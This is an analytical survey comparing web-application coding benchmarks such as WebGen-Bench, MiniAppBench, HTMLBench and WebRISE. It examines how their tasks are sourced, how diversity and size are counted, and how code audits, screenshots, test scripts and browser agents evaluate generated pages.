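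Lu and colleagues removed technical details so that the instructions would resemble those of people who can't program. But one of their examples, for a site where people share their skills, asks for the background to be cornsilk and the buttons and links to be peru. Both are CSS colour names that few non-programmers are likely to use.

### Does the "real user" mark hold up?

Zhang and colleagues' comparison table correctly lists WebGen-Bench as "no" for real-user queries. It lists MiniAppBench as "yes", which is true of its seed queries but could easily lead a reader to think that users typed the 500 tasks.

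Two other marks are harder to defend. SWE-bench has a "no", although its tasks are issue reports that real people filed because they wanted something fixed. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a study of errors by AI agents, describes these reports as written by actual users and notes that they are often incomplete, ambiguous or misleading, much like the requests people send to a model. *A11YN* (2025), which trains models to write accessible web pages, has a "yes", but its 300 test requests are "real-world" in the sense that people curated them from public web pages. This suggests that they describe existing pages rather than something a user asked a model to build.

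| Suite | Who wanted the result | What happened to the wording | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebCraftBench | Users of an internal arena | Anonymised and filtered | Not listed |
| WebCoderBench | Users of a partner's service | Anonymised and filtered, with conversations merged | Not listed |
| Cookie-Bench | Users for 514 queries, nobody for 486 | Lightly edited or rewritten | Not listed |
| MiniAppBench | Users, for the seeds | All rewritten, and 423 of 500 expanded by a model | Yes |
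| A11yn | Apparently nobody | Based on existing web pages | Yes |
| SWE-bench | People who reported issues | Mostly as filed | No |
| WebGen-Bench | Nobody | Students' ideas, written up by GPT-4o | No |

The "no" for SWE-bench would make sense if the column were about requests that people typed to an AI model, since SWE-bench's issue reports were meant for human developers. *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) argues that such reports don't reflect how developers talk to a chat assistant, and that benchmarks built on them make models look better than they are. But A11yn would then need a "no" as well, so neither reading seems to fit every row.

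A comparable table in WebCoderBench gives the source of the tasks, with entries such as "LLM + human experts", which is more useful than a yes or a no. Numbers would be better still, and for MiniAppBench, "77 from users, 423 expanded by a model" would fit in the same space.

### What real requests cost

Teams that build benchmarks from real requests discard most of those they examine. The WebCoderBench team kept 31% of its sample, and MiniAppBench's two filters left 35%. For SWE-bench Verified, *UTBoost* (2025) reports that 93 professional developers checked the tasks, and *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) reports that 68.3% of those they examined were filtered out. The criteria differ, so the similar figures are partly a coincidence. But all three teams preferred clear requests, and more thorough cleaning makes the remaining requests less like what people type.

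The users of one service may also differ from those of other services. The teams behind MiniAppBench, WebCraftBench and Cookie-Bench include people at Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu, all Chinese companies, and each suite depends largely on the traffic available to its team. WebCoderBench covers one week on one service, and a week before school exams might well contain more multiplication quizzes than a week in August. On an arena, some people type requests mainly to see what the models can do, not because they want the application.

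Neither WebCoderBench nor WebCraftBench has released its queries, so outsiders can't check the teams' labels or run a new model on the same tasks. Both teams have good reasons for this, including legal limits, business confidentiality and the fear that published queries will end up in training data. The WebCoderBench team is preparing another set of requests for publication.

Privacy is easier to handle when users agree to share their data. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects sessions from developers who install a logging tool, and by September 2026 it had more than 229,000 prompts from over 700 public software projects. *SWE-Together* (2026) is a benchmark made entirely from sessions that developers donated. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes one set of tasks built from SWE-chat, after a further round of removing personal details, and another built from a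 company's internal records with the owners' permission. Outsiders can inspect these collections to some extent, but people who let a tool log their programming are a particular group, which is unlikely to include the teacher.

Public requests bring a different risk, since models may have seen the answers in training. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a finding that models did worse on issues from outside SWE-bench than on those in it. It also cites an analysis of 251 attempted fixes, in which about a third of the issue reports already contained the complete solution. People who report a bug sometimes include the fix, so this second problem would exist even if models had never seen the issues in training.

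Keeping web application tasks private only partly prevents models from learning the solutions in advance. If a private task asks for a game of Snake, a model can still have learned from the many finished versions on the web.

### The case for inventing tasks

Invented tasks can avoid this problem by combining things in ways that nobody has published. They can also cover rare kinds of application. If only a few people in a sample asked for a page that archives old reports, a benchmark based only on that sample's requests would reveal very little about how well models build such pages. Invented tasks also contain no private data, so a team can publish them for others to check.

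Requests written by a model needn't sound artificial. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a study of prompts for measuring models' political leanings, people ranked prompts by how likely they were to have been written by a human. Real prompts came first 39.2% of the time, model-written ones 36.1% and templated ones 24.7%. Language models given the same task ranked the model-written prompts above the real ones, which is a good reason not to let a model decide which requests are realistic. Even when each prompt in a set sounds human, the mix of requests can still be unrealistic.

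Invented tasks also tend to become alike. Cookie-Bench's main reason for rejecting role-played queries was that they had turned into ordinary lists and forms. The WebGen-Bench team released 6,667 of its leftover instructions as training data, after removing those that were too similar to the test. Training on solutions to some of them raised one model's score from 9.5% to 38.2%, above the 27.8% of the best model in the original comparison. The score doesn't show whether the model became much better at building websites in general or just became used to one team's way of writing instructions.

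A benchmark could also use both kinds of request for the same task. Each model would build from the teacher's sentence as typed, and again from a version with the open questions settled. If the evaluator judged both results by what the teacher needed, the difference in scores would measure how much worse a model does when it has to work out those needs itself. Kim and colleagues did something similar for software repairs, using artificial requests because real users rarely ask for the same thing in two different ways.

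## Measuring how varied the tasks are

Benchmark builders usually describe how varied their tasks are by counting categories. MiniAppBench's comparison table, for example, grades diversity as "low" for fewer than three categories and "high" for more than five. But the count depends on how a team defines its categories, and no two teams define them the same way.

| Suite | Tasks | Broad categories | Finer categories |
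|---|---|---|---|
| WebGen-Bench | 101 | 3 | 13 |
| MiniAppBench | 500 | 6 | 25 |
| HTMLBench | 400 | 6 | 65 |
| ArtifactsBench | 1,825 | 9, including "Others" | Subcategories from a classifier |
| Cookie-Bench | 1,000 | 11 | 54 |

*HTMLCure* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HTMLBench, a set of single-page tasks, along with a method for repairing faulty pages. HTMLBench puts games and simulations in one family, while *ArtifactsBench* (2025) has a category for each. A suite of 50 games and 50 physics simulations would therefore fall into one HTMLBench family but two *ArtifactsBench* categories.

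The same problem affects whole suites. I-WebGenBench covers five scientific domains, which would give it a "mid" rating. MiniAppBench puts science in a single domain, with physics, chemistry and biology among its subclasses. Under that scheme, I-WebGenBench might have only one category and a "low" rating.

### One suite, several grades

Zhang and colleagues grade WebGen-Bench "mid" for variety, which fits its three major categories of website: content presentation, user interaction and data management. Lu and colleagues also divide these into thirteen minor categories, and counting those instead would raise the grade to "high".

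*WebGrader* (2026), a paper on training models for web development, gives a third count, "six overlapping" categories. These are probably the three kinds of website plus three kinds of check. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) explains that these are two separate ways of sorting the same 647 checks. Adding them would raise the grade to "high", but it would count every check twice.

| Suite | What somebody could count | Number | Grade |
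|---|---|---|---|
| WebGen-Bench | Major kinds of website | 3 | Mid |
| WebGen-Bench | Kinds of website plus kinds of check | 6 | High |
| WebGen-Bench | Minor kinds of website | 13 | High |
| Cookie-Bench | Static or dynamic | 2 | Low |
| Cookie-Bench | Domains | 11 | High |

Cookie-Bench can get either the highest or the lowest grade, depending on which of its scheme's three levels is used. The top level only separates static pages from dynamic ones, and the second has 11 domains. Tools and data analysis each appear under both static and dynamic pages, so there are nine distinct domain names. The third level has 54 categories in the published tables, but Yang and colleagues say the model that assigned the labels chose from 85.

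Interface cloning has the same difficulty. *DesignBench* (2025) has 900 web pages and three kinds of task (writing a page, editing one and repairing one), but it also covers 11 topics, nine types of edit and four ways of writing the code. It could be graded "mid" or "high". FullFront has three kinds of task too, yet Zhang and colleagues grade it "low".

Finer categories don't settle how varied the tasks are, because they can be hard to tell apart. Yang and colleagues compared their model's labels with people's on 540 queries, and 90.5% matched. About 80% of the errors involved three pairs of similar categories. In one case, people labelled a page of stock levels a "static data report" and the model labelled it a "static data display". The team then rewrote the definitions and estimates that more than 95% of the labels are now right. That estimate may be a little high, because the team tested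 the new definitions on the same 540 queries that revealed the errors.

### The effective number of categories

The number of categories also doesn't show how many tasks each one contains. A suite with 495 games and one task in each of five other categories would be graded "high" for having six categories, although 99% of its tasks are games.

The effective number of categories corrects for this. If p is a category's share of the tasks, the formula is:

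effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, Σ sums over all categories, and exp raises e (about 2.718) to the result. Six equal categories give 6, and a suite with everything in one category gives 1. The suite of 495 games gets 1.07. Ecologists use the same formula to compare how many species live in different places, with a species seen once counting less than a common one.

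None of the teams reports this number, so all the values here were calculated for this report from the published counts. The calculation for MiniAppBench's six domains follows.

| Domain | Tasks | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 187 | 0.374 | 0.368 |
| Games | 121 | 0.242 | 0.343 |
| Tools | 57 | 0.114 | 0.248 |
| Visualization | 56 | 0.112 | 0.245 |
| Humanities | 47 | 0.094 | 0.222 |
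| Lifestyle | 32 | 0.064 | 0.176 |
| Total | 500 | 1.000 | 1.602 |

(One table in the paper gives 64 for visualization, but this must be a misprint, since the subclasses add up to 56.)

The effective number is exp(1.602), or 4.96, so MiniAppBench is about as varied as a benchmark with five equal categories. This puts it at the very top of the "mid" band, although its count of six categories falls in the "high" band.

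*Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also uses six categories. Its 50 tasks start from deliberately incomplete requests. The categories hold 38%, 22%, 20%, 8%, 6% and 6% of the tasks. The terms add up to 1.562, so the effective number of categories is 4.77.

| Suite | Categories | Effective number (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Asuka-Bench | 6 | 4.8 |
| MiniAppBench, domains | 6 | 5.0 |
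| HTMLBench, families | 6 | 5.2 |
| WebCraftBench | 20 | 11.5 to 13 |
| MiniAppBench, subclasses | 25 | 21.5 |

The measure of variety for WebCraftBench is a range because Liu and colleagues report one combined figure for its twelve smallest categories. The whole range is more than a third below the benchmark's number of categories because 106 of its 369 requests are for entertainment.

It is better to publish the number itself than to convert it into a grade. The bands were meant for plain counts, so it would be harsh to downgrade MiniAppBench for falling 0.04 short of five. Moving three tasks from science to lifestyle would take it above the line. The three suites with six categories are about equally varied by this measure, yet a cut-off at five would put HTMLBench in a different grade from the other two.

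The effective number still depends on the scheme used to categorize the tasks. MiniAppBench's 500 tasks score 5.0 or 21.5, depending on which level of categories is used. The table can't show whether WebCraftBench is more varied than HTMLBench, because the two teams sorted their tasks differently. A fair comparison would require labeling both suites with one set of categories. Even a borrowed scheme may differ from the original. Wang and colleagues adopted theirs from ArtifactsBench, but three of their six categories (e-commerce, marketing and social) aren't among its nine main topics.

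### How many tasks are there?

Comparison tables also disagree about how many items a benchmark contains. The two tables compared earlier list 50 and 400 items for FullFront, while *ArtifactsBench* lists 1,800.

All three numbers come from one benchmark, *FullFront* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Its first version had 50 problems about designing a page, 400 about writing its code and 1,800 multiple-choice questions about what is on a page. The 50 in Zhang and colleagues' table probably refers to the design problems, although two types of coding problem also have 50 items each. Because the table lists FullFront under interface cloning, 400, the number of coding problems, would have been the more natural choice. The 1,800 questions don't require a model to build anything.

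*Web-Bench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes 50 projects with 20 tasks each, so its size can correctly be given as either 50 or 1,000. The tasks in a project build on one another, and if a model first fails at the sixth, its main score for that project is five out of twenty, regardless of what happens later. The 1,000 tasks are therefore far from being separate tests, and they cover only 50 applications.

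Most suites offer a choice of this kind.

| Suite | Applications requested | Smaller units |
|---|---|---|
| Web-Bench | 50 | 1,000 tasks, with about 3,600 test cases |
| Asuka-Bench | 50 | 784 test cases, with 2,402 expected outcomes |
| WebGen-Bench | 101 | 647 test cases |
| WebCraftBench | 369 | 5,088 acceptance criteria |
| HTMLBench | 400 | 6,000 test cases |

The first column of numbers is the one to use for judging variety, because running sixteen checks on one online shop tests that shop more thoroughly but doesn't make the tasks more varied. Some disagreements in the counts are harder to resolve. Yang and colleagues list 123 items for a suite called WebCompass and Liu and colleagues list 1,526, but neither group explains its figure in the table.

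### Differences that topics hide

Benchmarks usually sort tasks by topic, but this can miss the differences that matter most. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* reports WebGen-Bench scores for WebGen-Agent-7B, a small model trained to build websites, with the same 647 checks sorted in two ways.

| Sorted by kind of website | Score | Sorted by kind of check | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content presentation | 6.0% | Functions | 0.4% |
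| User interaction | 5.0% | Display of data | 3.8% |
| Data management | 5.6% | Design | 21.7% |

The right half shows that the model can often meet a design requirement but almost never makes a function work. The left half alone would suggest that the model is equally bad at everything. A suite with many topics and few functional checks would hide the model's weakness in functionality.

ArtifactsBench also sorts its tasks by how much interaction they involve, from static pictures to "intensive interaction". GPT-4o scored 40.6 on the static tasks and 35.0 on the most interactive ones. In HTMLBench, 338 of the 400 tasks require interaction. For the other 62, the points for interactivity are added to functionality, so that a static page doesn't lose marks for having no controls.

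Tasks also vary in difficulty, and most teams balance this deliberately. ArtifactsBench aimed for 30% easy, 40% medium and 30% hard tasks and ended up with 31%, 33% and 36%. It based its difficulty labels on the scores of more than 30 models, and MiniAppBench also based its labels on model performance. A "hard" task in these suites is one that the models of the time tended to fail, so it may be easy for a newer model.

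Cookie-Bench instead rates each query on six aspects, such as functional logic and visual design, and takes the highest rating as the overall difficulty. This rating doesn't depend on any particular model. However, the models did best on the medium tasks, not the easy ones, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to the easy requests specifying too little.

Real requests are simpler overall than the tasks in either kind of balanced suite. In WebCraftBench, 57% of requests are simple or very simple and 11% are complex or very complex.

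Yang and colleagues started with 637 queries in Chinese, 292 in English, 49 in Japanese and a few in other languages. They wanted 30% Chinese, 30% English and 40% spread over French, Spanish, Japanese, German, Korean and Portuguese, so they had a model translate surplus queries and kept the mix of topics and difficulty the same. The paper gives two sets of final counts, one of which adds up to only 796. This is a good way to test whether a model can handle a request in French, but it gives little evidence of what French speakers ask for, because most of the French queries began as Chinese or English ones.

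A suite's requests can also all be alike in one respect, such as how much detail they give. MiniAppBench rewrites every query to make it explicit, while Asuka-Bench deliberately removes details from every query. A model that is good at inferring missing details would have an advantage on Asuka-Bench that would not show up on MiniAppBench. WebCraftBench avoids this uniformity by mixing clear and vague requests.

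Duplicates reduce variety without changing any of the counts. WebCraftBench, Cookie-Bench and ArtifactsBench search for requests with similar text. ArtifactsBench also compares code and screenshots, which can catch two differently worded requests that lead to the same page. Yang and colleagues' final check compares short runs of characters, so it can miss duplicates that are worded differently, and it would miss a Chinese request and its French translation.

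Even a good comparison of meanings could miss a more important kind of repetition, in which tasks with different wording and subjects need almost the same program. For example, the same program could run a quiz on multiplication tables or a quiz on capital cities, with only the list of questions changed. MiniAppBench may be prone to this because most of its tasks are variants that a model wrote. Zhang and colleagues asked for variants with different scenarios and interactions, which should help, but they don't report how many of the final tasks share a seed.

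### Matching real traffic or covering rare kinds

A suite can't match what people ask for and also cover every kind of application equally. Zhang and colleagues found that games were very common in their traffic and reduced the share of games in MiniAppBench, though games still make up 24% of it. Wang and colleagues instead matched Asuka-Bench to their production traffic. As a result, utilities, data visualization and management systems account for 80% of its tasks, while marketing and social sites have only three tasks each.

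The choice can affect which model ranks first. On MiniAppBench, GLM-4.7 passed 18.3% of the tasks and MiniMax-M2.1 passed 17.1%. The comparison looks different when the results are broken down by domain.

| Domain | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 12.5% | 16.3% |
| Science | 10.5% | 12.5% |
| Tools | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| Humanities | 17.1% | 20.0% |
| Visualization | 35.2% | 27.3% |
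| Lifestyle | 48.4% | 19.2% |

MiniMax did better than GLM in four of the six domains, which contain 412 of the 500 tasks, but GLM is ahead overall because of its large lead in the other two. If half the tasks were games and the other domains kept their relative sizes, MiniMax would lead by 17.0% to 16.0% (again the author's own calculation). Gaps this small could be due to chance, but the example shows that the choice of task mix can affect which model comes out ahead.

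A high effective number is therefore not always desirable. A company that wants to know how satisfied its users will be should test on a mix as uneven as its own traffic. But a developer looking for a model's weaknesses needs many tasks of the rare kinds.

One suite can serve both purposes if its builders include enough tasks in every category for a reliable score and publish each category's score. The company can then multiply each score by that category's share of its own traffic and add up the results. For a service where 60% of requests are for games and 40% are for tools, GLM would get 0.6 × 12.5 + 0.4 × 20.0, or 15.5%, and MiniMax would get 19.1%. Asuka-Bench has only three tasks for social sites, so a single failure changes that category's score by 33 points.

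## Testing against checks written beforehand: code audits, screenshots, scripts and test cases

A benchmark can count only the faults its evaluator finds, however varied its tasks are. In many benchmarks, the evaluator works through checks written before any model had built anything. Some checks need only the source code, while others need an agent to operate the application in a browser.

A hypothetical page illustrates the differences. A user asks for "a to-do list that still works if I press Add without typing anything". The model builds a page with a text field, an "Add" button and a list of tasks. Pressing "Add" with the field empty shows the message "Please type a task" and disables the button, but the code never enables it again, so the user can't add another task without reloading the page. The page looks finished and works well until the first empty entry, the case the user asked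 about.

### Reading the code and the first screen

Liu and colleagues designed WebCoderBench's evaluator to work without clicking on anything. It calculates 24 metrics, each scored from 0 to 100. Four use a screenshot of the page as it first appears. The other twenty start from the code, though some also load the page in a browser. The table gives four examples.

| Metric | How the evaluator calculates it |
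|---|---|
| Layout sparsity | Finds the largest blank rectangle in the screenshot and lowers the score for a large one |
| Runtime console errors | Loads the page and takes off 20 points for each error per thousand lines of code |
| Error handling | Picks out functions that do risky things, such as storing data, and checks whether their code catches errors |
| Functional alignment | Has GPT-5-chat read the code and decide how many points on a checklist of the user's requirements it meets |

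For the to-do list, the functional checklist would probably include handling an empty entry. The judge model would find the lines that check for empty text and show the message, and could easily mark the point as met. To find the fault, it would have to notice that a line is missing. The error-handling metric doesn't help, because it checks for code that catches an operation's failure, and an empty entry doesn't make any operation fail.

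Some of the formulas also have odd effects. One console error in a page of 100 lines is ten errors per thousand lines, which reduces the score to zero. The same error in a page of 1,000 lines lowers the score by only 20 points, so a model could improve its score by writing longer code.

To combine the metrics into one score, Liu and colleagues surveyed staff at their partner company about which ones mattered most. Functional alignment ranked highest of nine groups, but it makes up only 13.8% of the score. The rest depends on things such as loading speed, accessibility and how well the page matches the requested look.

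Many pages have nothing for a particular metric to measure, and the evaluator leaves those pages out of that metric's average. This can make an overall score depend on very few pages. MiniMax Agent, which Liu and colleagues tested on 165 requests, came sixth of fourteen systems because it scored highly on the content quality metrics. Without them, its total would have been below average. Its best result among them was for the quality of images and videos, which the evaluator could score on only 25 of its pages.

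### Three screenshots and a checklist

*ArtifactsBench* adds a little interaction. Its evaluator opens the page and takes a screenshot before, during and after a scripted interaction. A judge model then receives the three screenshots, the original request, the tested model's full answer and a ten-item checklist for that task. Five items cover what is visible and five cover the code, and the judge scores each item out of ten. A language model drafted the checklists and people revised them.

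Whether screenshots reveal the fault in the to-do list depends on what the script does. If it adds "Buy milk", they show a list that works. If it presses "Add" with the field empty, the last screenshot shows a sensible message, so the page appears to work. The button may be grey in that screenshot, but many well-designed pages grey out a button while the field beside it is empty. The fault would be visible only if the script then tried to add another task.

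The judge also has the code, so it could notice that the line is missing. But it has the model's explanation too, and a confident statement that the page handles empty entries might make the judge less careful.

The choice of judge may also bias the results. In the main results, the judge was a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose own work came second with 56.8 points. A later preview of the same model came first with 57.0, and Claude 4 Sonnet was third with 55.8. The team repeated the evaluation with an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and reports that the two judges ranked the models very similarly. This supports the broad order of the models, but gives less support to gaps of a point or two.

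### Programs that press the buttons

A test script can go through a longer series of actions and check the result exactly. HTMLBench has an average of 15 test cases per task. Each is a small browser program that can click, type, hover, press keys, resize the window and check what is on the page. A good test for the to-do list would have three steps:

1. Press "Add" with the field empty.
2. Type "Buy milk" and press "Add" again.
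3. Check that "Buy milk" is in the list.

This test would always catch the fault, but a shorter test that stopped after the first step and checked for a message would always pass the same page.

Wu and colleagues combine the test results with other evidence. For a task that requires interaction, the 100 points come from five components.

| Component | Points | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 55 | The task's own test cases |
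| Visual design | 20 | Selected screenshots |
| Rendering | 10 | Checks that the page loads properly |
| Interactivity | 10 | General tests of the controls |
| Code quality | 5 | An automatic check of the code |

Only the visual score involves a model's judgment. One model describes the screenshots, and another assigns the points from that description without access to the screenshots.

The results are surprisingly close. GPT-5.4 passed 42.7% of the test cases, while Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, passed 35.4%. They scored 1.0 and 0.9 out of 10 for interactivity. But they averaged 87.7 and 48.2 on the public tasks from MiniAppBench, where an agent tries out each page.

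Some disagreement is natural because the tasks differ, but a gap this small on HTMLBench is suspicious. Many of its tests may check things that nearly every page gets right or nearly every page gets wrong. Some may also fail good pages. Wu and colleagues avoided tests that depend on how one particular page is written, but a script still has to find the button, and one that searches for the word "Add" could miss a button marked with a plus sign. Running the tests on pages that people had confirmed to be correct would help show whether they fail good pages.

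The separate test results are still useful, because the total can rise when they do not. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, trained versions of a 9-billion-parameter model on web pages that another model had repaired. For one version, a vision model chose which repairs to keep. For another, a repair was kept only if checks in a browser showed that it worked and broke nothing else. The table compares both with a version trained on pages that had not been through this process.

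| Training pages | HTMLBench score | Test cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 44.5 | 34.1% |
| Repairs chosen by a vision model | 48.0 | At most 34.0% |
| Repairs confirmed in a browser | 49.3 | 40.6% |

Choosing repairs by appearance raised the score by 3.5 points, but the model passed no more tests than before. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

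### Why a change on the page is not enough

*I-WebGenBench* uses one general test for all of its applications, which avoids the work of writing 15 tests for every task. A program finds the buttons, sliders and text fields on a page, tries each of them, and checks after each action whether the DOM has changed. The application's interaction rate depends on these changes. A separate build rate measures how often the code could be turned into a running page.

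This is a good way to find controls that do nothing. Qwen-3.5 built all the biology applications, but its interaction rate on them was 13.4%, compared with 66.3% for GPT-5.4, the highest in that field.

However, a change in the DOM doesn't mean that the page worked correctly. On the to-do page, an empty entry makes a message appear and disables the button. Both change the DOM, so the fault would count as evidence that the page is interactive. A calculator that shows 2 + 2 = 5 would pass for the same reason.

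The test can also fail a page that works, because changes to a drawing on a canvas don't show up in the DOM. This is a problem for a benchmark of scientific applications. *I-WebGenBench* also uses a model to judge from screenshots whether the changes make sense, which should catch some of these errors but is less exact than the general test.

The definition of the interaction rate is also unclear. Under the published formula, an application counts as interactive if any action changes the DOM, and the rate is the share of applications that are interactive. But GPT-5.4's rate for chemistry was 50.7%, which no whole number of applications can give. The build rates imply that there were 41 chemistry applications, and 20 of 41 is 48.8% while 21 is 51.2%. The figure is more likely the share of controls that responded in each application, averaged across applications. An application with ten buttons,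 only one of which works, would score 10% by that method but count as fully successful under the formula.

### Test cases in plain language

Test scripts are hard to use when every model builds its page differently. FrontendBench uses them for 148 tasks, and Wang and colleagues call this approach brittle. A person told to "add a task" will find the right button whether it is labelled with a word or a plus sign, and a capable evaluator agent can too.

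The test cases in WebGen-Bench are written in ordinary English, and each has an operation and an expected result. For example, one case for a skill-sharing site is to search for users with a particular skill, and the results should show only people who have it. GPT-4o drafted the cases, then two doctoral students revised them independently and resolved the differences between their versions.

The WebVoyager agent carries out each assigned test case in a browser, using screenshots to decide what to do next. It marks the case YES, PARTIAL or NO. These count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and the site's score is their average. In Lu and colleagues' first comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got YES on 22.6% of the cases and PARTIAL on 7.6%, for a score of 26.4%.

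The to-do list might have two relevant test cases. In one, the agent presses "Add" with the field empty and checks that a message appears. In the other, it adds "Buy milk" and checks that the item appears in the list. If the agent starts each case on a freshly loaded page, the faulty page passes both, because the fault appears only when somebody uses one feature after the other.

*WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach with many more tests, about 3,000 in total, for 149 ordinary web pages and 70 interactive 3D simulations. The model receives a detailed description of the page and a list of the elements it must contain, rather than a loose request. Each test lists what must be true at the start, the steps to take and the conditions to check at the end. An agent carries out each test in at most 15 steps, and the score again gives half credit for partial success.

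Pages that don't build count as failures, which greatly affects how the models compare. The table gives results on the ordinary pages for three of the eight models.

| Model | Failed to build | Overall score | Score on pages that built (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.4% | 46.1% | 66% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.6% | 40.8% | 76% |
| Kimi K2 | 46.3% | 39.3% | 73% |

Claude comes first overall because more of its pages build, but it does worst of the three among pages that build. The other two may have failed to build the harder pages, so the last column doesn't prove that they write better interactions. Still, somebody whose coding harness repairs build errors automatically would learn little from the overall score.

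A more basic difficulty is that the agent can fail a test on a page that works. *TeleGen* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an application for recording calls to clients, where the user picks a client from an ordinary dropdown menu. The menu loaded the right names, and most people would have had no trouble with it, but the testing agent never managed to select one, so the application failed. After a repair agent replaced the menu with large clickable cards, the application passed. Liu and colleagues consider this confusion between faults in the application and faults in the tester one of the main weaknesses of interactive benchmarks.

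In the same study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 61.7% on WebGen-Bench at its first attempt and 76.2% after repair, but the repair agent had the test cases, the expected results and a record of which tests had failed. The higher score shows that the agent could fix known faults, and isn't comparable with the score of a model that never saw the tests.

### Following the page from one state to the next

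*WebRISE* (2026) tests what happens when one action follows another. For each of its 442 tasks, it has a contract that lists the states the page can be in and the transitions between them. A state is a situation the user can see, such as a list with one task in it. A transition gives the agent a goal and specifies what must be true afterwards. Part of a contract for the to-do list might look like this:

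| Starting state | Goal for the agent | What must be true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Add "Buy milk" | The list contains "Buy milk" |
| One task in the list | Press "Add" with the field empty | The page shows a message and the list is unchanged |
| Message showing | Add "Call Sam" | The list contains both tasks and the message is gone |

The faulty page passes the first two transitions and fails the third. The evaluator reaches each starting state by replaying steps that have already worked, so the third transition begins just after the empty entry rather than on a fresh page.

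During each transition, the evaluator records changes in the DOM, including brief ones such as a loading sign, and compares screenshots from before and after. The transition passes only if the agent reaches its goal and every check succeeds. If the evaluator can't reach the starting state, the transition scores zero. A page can therefore lose many points because of one broken early step, even if its later features would have worked.

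The contracts include 2,276 requirements that the user states and 2,995 that the user doesn't. If our user had asked only for "a to-do list", a sensible response to an empty entry would be an unstated requirement. It is reasonable to test for these because real users expect them, but a model can lose points for choosing a different, equally good behaviour. *WebRISE* warns that most of the people who supplied its tasks come from one region, and that users elsewhere may expect pages to behave differently.

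GPT-5.5 did best, completing 65.6% of transitions when given a video of the desired page in use. Visual quality was a poor predictor of how many transitions a model completed. With one form of the written requests, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 80.8 out of 100 for visual quality but completed only 15.5% of transitions.

To compare evaluators, *WebRISE* put 25 faults into pages that had previously passed their contracts. The contracts caught 16 of the faults. Test cases in the style of WebGen-Bench caught eight if any answer other than YES counted as a detection, and only one if the answer had to be NO. This is good evidence that testing sequences of actions helps, but the gap could be smaller with other faults, because *WebRISE* chose faults involving the page's state, which its contracts are designed to find.

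Task selection is another reason for caution. The team kept a task only if the evaluator could work through the whole contract on a page built to meet the requirements. This filter makes the scores easier to trust by removing many unfair tests, but it probably also removes some applications that people can use easily and a browser agent can't.

### How much do the tests cover?

Tsai and colleagues measure coverage by the share of a page's elements that at least one test touches. They report 97.23% for WebUIProof and 49.24% for WebGen-Bench. Lu and colleagues, however, say WebGen-Bench's test cases cover every requirement in its instructions.

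Both statements could be true, because one requirement in an instruction can involve several elements. A test case that searches for a user by skill may cover the requirement for a search feature without touching the filter menu beside it. The figures also favour WebUIProof because of how it was built. An agent listed the elements of each page, and the team asked it for another test whenever the existing tests missed an element, so coverage should be nearly 100%. WebGen-Bench's instructions contain no such list, so somebody has to decide which elements to count before calculating a percentage.

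Tests can also cover every element of a page and still miss much of its behaviour. On the to-do page, a single test that adds "Buy milk" uses all three main elements (the text field, the button and the list), so it reaches 100% coverage without trying an empty entry. A better measure for this page would count situations, such as adding a task to an empty list, to a full list or after a mistake. *WebRISE* comes closer by counting transitions, but its percentages are still based only on the transitions that somebody wrote down.

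### What fixed checks do well

Like comparisons of screenshots, fixed checks are easy to repeat. HTMLBench runs the same actions on every model's page, so a difference between two scores can't come from one page being tested more thoroughly. Agents are less consistent, since they may take a different route each time, and a new version of the underlying model can change the results. *WebRISE* recommends using its scores to rank models rather than as exact measurements.

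As in VISTA, a failed check also points to a particular fault. In one of *WebRISE*'s examples, a user unticks the only selected item in a shopping cart. The tick disappears, but the total stays the same and the checkout button still works. The record shows which conditions failed.

A test's outcome doesn't always show why an application failed. If a button does nothing, it could have lost its connection to the program, or the program could have handled the click but failed to update the page. These faults look the same from outside but need different repairs. When Luo and colleagues gave a repair agent only the outcome of each test, the repaired applications passed 438 of WebGen-Bench's 647 cases. When they also gave it a summary of what had happened inside the application during the test, the number rose to 493.

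The other advantage is cost. Lu and colleagues estimate that a person needs at least a minute for each WebGen-Bench case, which comes to 10.8 hours and about $378 per model. An agent costs much less, and a script costs almost nothing to run. Writing the checks costs the most, but a team can reuse them for every new model until the models have learned the answers.

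## Testing with an agent that explores freely

Whoever writes a test in advance has to know roughly what the model will build. This is easy for a to-do list, because nearly every version has a text field, a button and a list. It is much harder for an application that shows universal gravitation, which is Zhang and colleagues' example. One model might build a falling apple, and another might show water running downhill, the tides or the orbits of the planets. A script written to click on a stone would fail on all of these, although any of them could be a good answer.

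A test case written in plain language still works if a button has an unexpected label, but not if the application is a different kind from the one the test writer expected. For example, "Drop the object and check that it speeds up" works for an application about a falling apple but not for one about the tides. Some benchmarks therefore let an evaluator agent look at the finished application, choose which actions to try, and work out what should happen after each one. A test writer would otherwise make these decisions in advance.

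### MiniAppEval: one agent explores and scores

MiniAppEval is the evaluator for MiniAppBench. Its agent, which has the query, the source code, the running page and a reference, starts with a clean browser and uses Playwright to do five kinds of things:

- click on something
- type text or press keys
- fill in a form
- wait for something to appear or change
- run JavaScript inside the page

Running JavaScript is especially useful when the agent tests games. In a fireworks game, where a person would have to aim and click, the agent can trigger a firework from inside the program and read the program's variables to see what happened. Zhang and colleagues tell the agent to try this method first for such games.

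One request was for a simulator in which the user makes choices over a simulated week. The reference, a list of points to inspect, included the end of the seven-day cycle, and the agent found that the simulation stopped after five days. Without the reference, it might have played through two days, seen that the buttons worked and moved on. Stopping too early is a real risk because Zhang and colleagues also tell the agent to use as few steps as possible, so that its records don't become too long for the model to read.

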